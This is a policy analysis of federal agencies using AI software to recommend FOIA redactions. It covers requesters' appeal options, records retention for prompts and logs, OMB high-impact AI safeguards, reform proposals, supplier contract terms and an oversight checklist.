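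The October 30 refusal included a Vaughn index listing 30 records (60 pages), all withheld in full. The table follows the description in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions | Description or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 | The framework itself |
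| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 | Identify "trusted partners", derived from confidential customer lists |

Nothing indicates that AI recommended any of these withholdings, and an office can easily review 60 pages by hand.

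Protect Democracy could use the index to challenge the withholding. The White House says it finalized the framework on August 1, so the group could ask how a document dated July 31 can still be predecisional. Winning that argument wouldn't be enough to get the framework released, because the government also claims the presidential communications privilege under Exemption 5, and Exemptions 1 and 3 would each justify withholding the same text if they applied.

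The decision to withhold the 28 emails and letters may be easier to contest. The government's reason for withholding them concerns the partners' identities. If some of the messages also contain general conditions or instructions, Protect Democracy could ask why the government can't delete the names and release the rest. The government told the group that it could release no reasonably segregable information from any of the 60 pages. A judge could test that claim by reading the pages in private, which would take an hour or two.

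Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which AI companies take part in a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, but Bot Mutiny found no record with that description in the index. Because there is no redaction to dispute, Protect Democracy would have to challenge the search to find out why.

An agency using AI could generate an index like this in seconds, repeating one reason for all 28 records. That is fine if the reason is true of every record, but someone has to read them to know.

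### Getting the tool's instructions and logs

A requester who suspects that the software led to a wrong redaction may want to see its instructions, its cut-off for recommending a redaction, its recommendations, and the log of what reviewers did with them. FOIA gives people a right to existing records but doesn't require agencies to answer questions, so what the requester can get depends largely on what the agency kept.

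The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), dated August 21, gives agencies a lot of discretion on this point. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that using AI does not by itself create a federal record that an agency must retain. Whether material counts as a record depends on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it, used it for official business or put it in an agency system. A saved prompt that staff use for official work is likely a record. An unused answer to an employee's question likely isn't, and neither is a commercial program such as ChatGPT unless the agency significantly modified it.

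The table applies these rules to a redaction tool.

| Material | Likely status | Objection the agency might raise |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and cut-off | A record, if staff save them and use them for official work | They reveal investigative techniques or belong to the supplier |
| Recommended redactions | A record, if the agency saves and uses them, but perhaps a short-lived one | Deliberative process privilege |
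| Log of reviewers' decisions | A record, if the agency captures it for official business | Deliberative process privilege |
| Accuracy tests | A record | Deliberative process privilege |
| Contract with the supplier | A record | Confidential business information |
| Unmodified commercial model | Not a record | None needed |

The National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency could put a marked-up copy in this category and delete it once the release copy is ready, before the requester sees any redactions. The better reading is that the agency still needs the marked-up copy, because the requester has at least 90 days to appeal and the agency may have to defend its decisions in court.

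In its guidance, the National Archives says an agency may decide that its FOIA staff must save the prompts they use to search for records, since an official may later have to describe the search in a declaration. The same reason applies to redaction prompts, but the National Archives doesn't mention them and leaves each agency to decide whether to save them.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Some AI products let users switch logging off, so an agency might have no log to release. But keeping every keystroke of 3.4 million government AI users would make the useful records hard to find among the trivial ones. A redaction tool is an easier case because its log concerns formal decisions about a legal right, and each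 entry belongs to a numbered request.

If the material exists, the agency may still claim an exemption. A recommended redaction is advice that comes before a decision, which is what the deliberative process privilege covers, but the privilege exists partly to keep officials frank, and publishing a program's recommendations won't inhibit the program. The agency has a stronger argument for withholding the log, which would show where an employee disagreed with the tool and perhaps why. The privilege is a weak basis for withholding standing instructions that the agency applies to every request, because they are closer to its policy than to advice about what the policy should be.

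The nearest precedent, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*, concerns paper notes. In 2016, a federal court in Washington rejected the FBI's policy of withholding all search slips and processing notes that it had created over the previous 25 years while handling requests for investigative files. A requester could argue that an agency likewise can't withhold its redaction logs as a category, although the agency might still justify withholding particular entries.

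Requests like these can be slow. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for the training documents that the Justice Department gave the people who redacted the Epstein files. A judge denied an injunction in the case, which FOIA Advisor covered in April 2026.

The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues more broadly that people are entitled to know the prompts, data and programming behind an AI's output, just as they are entitled to know which officials helped form a policy. The comparison works well for prompts. But the agency may never have had a supplier's training data, and FOIA doesn't require it to obtain records it doesn't have.

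### When the supplier objects

Ronald Capaldi's article in the Journal of the National Association of Administrative Law Judiciary (2025) deals with material that agencies have obtained from contractors. According to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025), Capaldi worries that agencies could use Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, to withhold details of procedures that contractors develop for using AI on FOIA requests. He recommends audits, clarifying the exemption to prevent this, and requiring agencies to explain publicly how they use the systems.

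The concern is reasonable because the Supreme Court made commercial information easier to withhold in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information can now count as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government with an assurance of privacy, even if releasing it would cause no substantial competitive harm. MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help* calls the growing use of commercial exemptions one of the most worrying trends in FOIA and warns that partnerships with AI companies could make it worse.

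Suppliers also have a legitimate interest in keeping their prompts secret, since a competitor could quickly copy what may have taken months to write. But an instruction such as "leave the names of senior officials visible" is a rule about the public's rights, and an agency shouldn't be able to keep it secret because a contractor wrote it. Exemption 4 covers information the government obtains from outside, so it generally shouldn't cover instructions written by agency staff. An agency can avoid much of the problem by writing its own legal instructions and stating in the contract that it may publish them.

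### What a requester can do

The main deadlines are the same whether or not the agency used AI.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Agency decides on the request | 20 working days, plus up to 10 in unusual circumstances |
| Requester appeals | By the date in the decision letter, at least 90 days after the decision |
| Agency rules on the appeal | 20 working days, with the same possible extension |
| Requester seeks mediation | No fixed deadline, but asking doesn't extend the time to appeal |
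| Requester sues | After losing the appeal, or after the agency misses a deadline and before it responds; generally within six years |

The first step is to ask the agency's FOIA liaison, who may simply answer, whether AI recommended the redactions. The requester can also file a request for "records sufficient to show" which software the agency used on the file, with its instructions, settings and log. Ideally, the requester should do this as soon as the decision letter arrives, because the log could be deleted before the request is filed. The Justice Department's FOIA regulations, for example, forbid it to destroy records only while a request for them is pending.

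Next, the requester should look for passages that appear more than once, starting with email threads. Other copies may be in an agency's online reading room, a court file, or a release to another requester on MuckRock. In the Corvane records, the reporter might find the number of complaints redacted on page 14 but visible on page 31, in a copy of the email that a colleague forwarded. If every copy has the same redaction, that shows only that the agency was consistent.

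The appeal should identify particular redactions and explain what is wrong with each. A complaint that the whole release "looks automated" gives the appeals officer nothing to fix. For the Corvane email, the reporter could write:

> I appeal the redaction marked (b)(5) at the end of page 14. The same email appears on page 31, where the number of complaints is visible. That number is a fact, and its release on page 31 shows you can separate it from any advice. Please release all other factual text in the passage. For anything you still withhold, please state whether the agency has made the decision the advice concerned, and what specific harm release would cause now. If software recommended this redaction, please have an employee review the passage without seeing the recommendation, and preserve the software's instructions, settings and log for this request.

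MuckRock says many people now ask a chatbot to write their appeals, and warns that the results may cite irrelevant or nonexistent cases. Requesters should look up every citation before sending an appeal, and FOIA Wiki's free case summaries can help.

The decision letter gives the address for appeals. In a January letter, the Department of Justice (2026) told a requester to file any appeal within 90 days of the response and, if appealing by mail, to mark both the letter and the envelope "Freedom of Information Act Appeal". The requester was already suing, but the department said the statute still required it to give notice of the right to appeal.

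If the appeal fails, the requester can ask OGIS to mediate. Mediation is free and suits a dispute over a few redactions, since OGIS can ask the agency to reconsider them or explain them better. OGIS can't order a release. A requester who contacts OGIS before appealing should still file the appeal on time.

The last step is a lawsuit, which a requester can lose by skipping the appeal. In a case summarized in the Department of Justice's *Stevens v. ICE* (2024), agencies argued that the plaintiff had failed to appeal several of their responses. She admitted this for some of them, and the judge granted the agencies summary judgment. The exception for missed agency deadlines is easy to invoke, and American Oversight (2026) did so in two short paragraphs of a complaint.

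A requester with an urgent need can ask for expedited processing, which an agency must grant or refuse within ten days. Protect Democracy filed its request on August 7. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on August 17 and the group appealed the next day, according to El-Mallawany (2026) in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*. The group sued two weeks later and asked for an immediate order, which few requesters have the lawyers to do. It received its index 84 days after the original request.

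Someone who finds the same needless redaction in many releases might challenge the agency's practice as a whole. FOIA Advisor describes a suit over the closure of the FOIA office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a judge let such a claim proceed because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged widespread delays and stonewalling. A requester could make a similar claim about a tool whose cut-off is too low, but would need evidence from more than one file.

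Even a successful suit can take years. TRAC sued the immigration agencies in December 2023 and won in March 2026, when the judge ordered them to begin producing the data.

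## Rules and oversight for agencies that use these tools

FOIA applies to every redaction, whether a person or a program proposed it, but it has no rules for testing or supervising the software. The closest rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The memo covers all kinds of AI across the executive branch and adds safeguards for "high-impact" uses. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document those safeguards, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

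The memo replaced one from the Biden administration. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, it merged separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a pattern search for Social Security numbers, but it does cover classifiers and large language models.

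### Whether redaction counts as high-impact

The memo lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control and parole decisions. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Marshall points out that the list leaves out FOIA processing and calls this a mistake. The closest category covers requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits", but its examples are loans and public housing.

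The omission matters because an agency can apparently conclude, without publishing anything, that an unlisted use isn't high-impact. For a listed use, an official who reaches that conclusion has to put it in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary.

But the list is not exhaustive, and OMB tells agencies to make the final decision using the memo's definition. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six areas. One is an individual's privacy, and releasing a page that identifies Maria Ostrow would plainly affect hers. Another is access to critical government resources or services, which might cover a reporter's access to records, though less clearly. A third includes information marked as sensitive or classified, which seems to cover the State Department's declassification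 work unless the model is part of a national security system.

It is harder to say whether a recommendation is "a principal basis" for the decision when an employee has to approve it. Human involvement alone doesn't rule this out, because the memo allows for a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight". But according to a footnote, AI can be part of such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

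Whether a redaction tool counts as high-impact depends on how staff review its marks. If an analyst reads the whole email about Corvane, calls the director's office and narrows the mark, the decision rests mainly on the analyst's own work. If staff approve marks at five seconds each, the decision rests mainly on the software's work. If nobody reads the unmarked text, passages are released only because the software didn't mark them. In the last two cases, the tool should count as high-impact when it handles personal information.

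An agency that reviews every page carefully could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, but each agency judges its own review. If OMB added FOIA to the list, as Marshall wants, agencies would at least have to explain that judgment in writing.

### What the safeguards would add

Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow seven practices: testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The memo lets FOIA offices adapt their existing appeals process. The testing and the impact assessment would add the most to what these offices already do.

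The test must reflect the conditions the agency expects in real use. The assessment must compare the tool with the existing process and estimate the tool's effects on privacy. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The memo doesn't require agencies to publish these assessments, so a requester might have to file a FOIA request to get one.

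The appeal provision could also help people named in records. It calls for timely human review for "individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions", when appropriate. A requester can already appeal a redaction, but Ostrow has no comparable way to object before the agency releases an email about her. Notifying everyone named in a large file would be impractical, so an agency might notify only those whom release could seriously harm.

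An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but they should still follow the safeguards where feasible.

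The memo doesn't define "limited". HHS's pilot covered 57,900 pages in its two large tests alone, and the State Department's cable model was still labeled a pilot after 450,000 cables, although neither department has necessarily relied on the exemption. Under the memo, people who interact with a pilot should also be able to opt out where possible, but a witness can't do so if she doesn't know that the software is processing a file about her.

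### The missing Justice Department guidance

The Justice Department's Office of Information Policy advises agencies on FOIA, so it is the obvious office to explain how these safeguards apply to redaction. Marshall writes that a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee, on which he served, called in 2024 for guidance on using AI, and that the department had issued none by September 30, 2026.

The subcommittee's report, published by the National Archives in March 2024, only partly supports him. It says the Justice office "should consider" guidance on telling requesters when and how an agency has used AI, including for redaction, but this appears under "Additional Remarks", not among the formal recommendations. The report also favors best practices for AI in general, but it doesn't propose accuracy standards or rules for human review.

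The formal recommendation was only for requests for information, which invite companies to describe their AI tools. The full FOIA Advisory Committee adopted it 17 to 0, according to its *April 4* (2024) minutes. The minutes record no vote on guidance at that meeting, so the result doesn't show that members chose further study over guidance. A year later, OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2025 Report for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) listed the recommendation as pending.

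Guidance may have seemed less urgent then because most agencies had told the Justice Department in 2023 that they had no plans to use machine learning for FOIA. The department wrote that year that the technology needed "human monitoring and appropriate safeguards", but a FOIA officer can't work out from that phrase how many pages to check.

The final draft of the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), dated July 14, makes 11 recommendations, none about AI redaction. It leaves the next committee, which serves until 2028, to evaluate whether AI can make responses more efficient. In 2020, the committee had already recommended research into AI that identifies exempt material. Agencies acquired the tools while the committee was still recommending research, market surveys and evaluation.

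Turnover is part of the explanation. The Justice office had no representative on the committee for 11 months after its director left in March 2025, and the replacement left in early July 2026. The committee also chose to focus on what FOIA staff said they needed. In focus groups, staff wished for AI-assisted redaction, and the committee describes them as "drowning". Some had reservations about technology in general. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Implementation Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), which covers the 52 people in those groups, notes a warning that technology can also multiply the volume of work.

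The July report recommends that Congress require agencies to publish regular logs of their FOIA requests with at least 13 fields, including the exemptions cited. The logs could easily cover AI too, with another field showing whether software recommended the redactions. Researchers could then compare the outcomes of thousands of requests, which they can't do now.

### What the proposals would require

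Marshall would have agencies sort each use of AI by the likelihood and severity of harm, a formula he takes from the European Union's AI Act. He rates acknowledgment letters and questions about a request's status as low risk, and decisions at the core of FOIA as high risk. He would combine these ratings with his test of whether a tool gets more non-exempt information to the public, and faster.

Sorting risk by task is a sensible start, but "redaction" is too broad to have a single risk level, since redacting Social Security numbers needs much less checking than redacting advice. Some letters are also riskier than they look, such as those asking a requester to clarify a request, which can pause the agency's deadline. If software sends one unnecessarily, it causes a delay that may not show up in an accuracy test.

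*AI Meets FOIA Law* (Coyle, 2026) bases its protocol on what the statute, regulations and courts already require of an agency. The protocol calls for logs, a Vaughn index entry for every redaction, and redaction only on copies. Working on copies takes very little effort and keeps the original text available for an appeal or a judge. Writing an entry for every redaction in HHS's set of 13,089 pages, however, would take about 23 times as long as reading the pages.

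The audits that Capaldi recommends could reveal a pattern that no single requester would notice, such as a tool that hides officials' names in every file. An audit needn't take much staff time. Two employees who each redact the same 400-page sample at 36 pages an hour would need about 22 hours in total, plus time to settle their disagreements and score the tool.

| Proposal | What an agency would have to do | Who could enforce it | Main cost |
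|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | Rank uses by risk, reduce the worst risks, and measure speed and disclosure | OMB and chief AI officers, if FOIA joins the presumed list | Comparing requests handled with and without the tool |
| Coyle | Keep logs, index every redaction, redact only copies | Judges in FOIA lawsuits, or Congress for all requests | Thousands of hours of indexing for a large file |
| Capaldi | Undergo audits and explain its use of AI publicly | Inspectors general, or Congress by statute | Days of expert time per audit |
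| 2024 subcommittee | Tell requesters when it used AI | The Justice Department, through guidance and annual reports | A sentence in each letter or a notice online |

The subcommittee's proposal that agencies disclose their use of AI in advance is the easiest to carry out and should come first, because a requester who doesn't know that an agency used AI won't ask for its logs. The subcommittee argued that disclosure would also make it easier for agencies to explain a search or review in court. But disclosure alone doesn't show whether the tool works, so agencies would still need Marshall's measurements or Capaldi's audits.

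### The case against heavy rules

Rules can delay the use of a good tool and make requesters wait longer. If a FOIA office closes 1,000 requests a month and a tool would let it close 43 percent more, an extra six months of approval would delay about 2,600 requests. If the tool would let it close only 11 percent more, the extra time would delay about 660.

Compliance also costs money that could pay for staff. At the April 2024 meeting, Catrina Pavlik-Keenan of Homeland Security told the FOIA Advisory Committee that AI cost more than hiring people, and that both came out of the same budget. Running a model costs far less now, but an agency still has to pay for security approval, training and testing. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to reconcile AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules, especially when deciding at what point in a purchase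 to do the risk assessments. A department can assign a lawyer to this question, but a commission with two FOIA employees may give up on the tool.

The rules would also be stricter for software than for employees. No agency has to measure how many names its employees miss before letting them redact by hand, and in McDonald's experiment people working without software missed two thirds of the sensitive documents. If only software has to pass a test, agencies may keep redacting by hand even though it is slower and performs worse.

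These are good objections to requiring an index entry for every phone number, but they are much weaker against a 400-page test, which takes days and can run while the agency negotiates the contract. Testing employees on the same pages would address the lopsidedness. Faster processing is also worth less if the tool over-redacts. The July report warns that better funding and staffing will accomplish only half the mission if they produce "nothing more than quicker denials", and the same applies to software.

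Workable rules would therefore require every agency to disclose its use of these tools, test them separately on each exemption, keep logs, and make redactions on copies of the records. Agencies could write individual reasons only for redactions of advice and other difficult material, and group the entries for names and numbers. This would keep most of the time savings while giving requesters and auditors a record to examine.

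### What the contract should settle

An agency that buys its tool can lose control of the evidence it would need to comply with any of these rules. Most of the OMB memo's guidance on AI contracts is recommended rather than required, so whether the agency keeps control of that evidence depends largely on the contract it negotiates.

The contract should specify which of the supplier's employees and subcontractors may see the records, and when the supplier must delete them. A redaction tool receives unredacted files, so the supplier's servers may hold names that the exemptions protect. The supplier may also have a conflict of interest. If Customs and Border Protection used its Google tool on a file about bids for cloud services, the file might contain the confidential prices of Google's competitors. The agency could process such files on its own computers or bar the supplier's employees from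 opening them.

OMB advises agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial products on government data without "express permission from the agency", so the decision is the agency's and Ostrow has no say in it. OMB's memo warns that a model may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop it. The ban should also cover reviewers' decisions, because each mark an analyst accepts or rejects becomes a labeled example that a supplier could use for training. Training could also be useful, since a model that learns from corrected mistakes may get better at reviewing the agency's records. The agency could allow this for a private copy that no other customer uses.

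The agency also needs to own the logs and be able to read them without the supplier's software. Otherwise it could lose the history of its redactions when it changes suppliers, possibly in the middle of a lawsuit. Requesters generally have six years to sue, which is longer than many software contracts last.

Finally, the agency needs the right to test each version before using it. If an agency can't access the underlying model, OMB lets it either query the tool and observe the results or send test data to the supplier and get results back. Querying is safer because it keeps the test pages from the supplier. OMB also warns in the memo against letting suppliers train on test data.

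A contract could cover most of this in a few sentences:

> The supplier will not use any record, recommended redaction or reviewer's decision to train or improve a product, except a model that only this agency uses. The agency owns all logs and may export them at any time in a common format. The agency may test any version of the tool and publish the results. The supplier will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, and the agency may keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

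A supplier may charge more for these terms, particularly for keeping an old version running. An agency that can't afford them could accept shorter notice and rerun its test on the day of the update.

### A checklist for inspectors, legislators and journalists

An inspector general can demand most of the documents below, and a congressional committee can press for them in letters and hearings. A journalist will usually have to file FOIA requests for the ones agencies don't publish. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, so the inventory is the place to start. The National Archives' inventory, for example, once listed a FOIA pilot that would search for records and redact them.

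Current rules don't require every document in the table. An agency that keeps no log of changes to its tool's settings may not have broken any rule, but it can't prove who changed them.

| Question | Document that would prove the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the agency use AI to recommend redactions? | The tool's entry in the public AI inventory |
| Has anyone decided whether the tool is high-impact? | The decision in the chief AI officer's central records |
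| If it is a pilot, how large is it and when does it end? | The chief AI officer's certification, with the pilot plan |
| Has the agency waived a safeguard? | The published summary of the waiver and its justification |
| Who accepted the risk? | The signed impact assessment, with the independent reviewer's comments |
| How often does the tool miss exempt text or mark public text? | A test report with both counts for each exemption and the number of pages people read in full |
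| Do staff read the text that the tool leaves unmarked? | The written review procedure, checked against logs of time spent per page |
| Who changed the instructions or the cut-off, and when? | A dated log of changes with names |
| May the supplier see the records or train on them? | The access and data clauses of the signed contract |
| Can the agency reconstruct a disputed redaction? | For one closed request, the original page, the tool's recommendation and the reviewer's decision |
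| Do requesters learn that the agency used AI? | A recent decision letter or the notice on the agency's FOIA website |
| Does the public get more information, sooner? | A comparison of similar requests handled with and without the tool |
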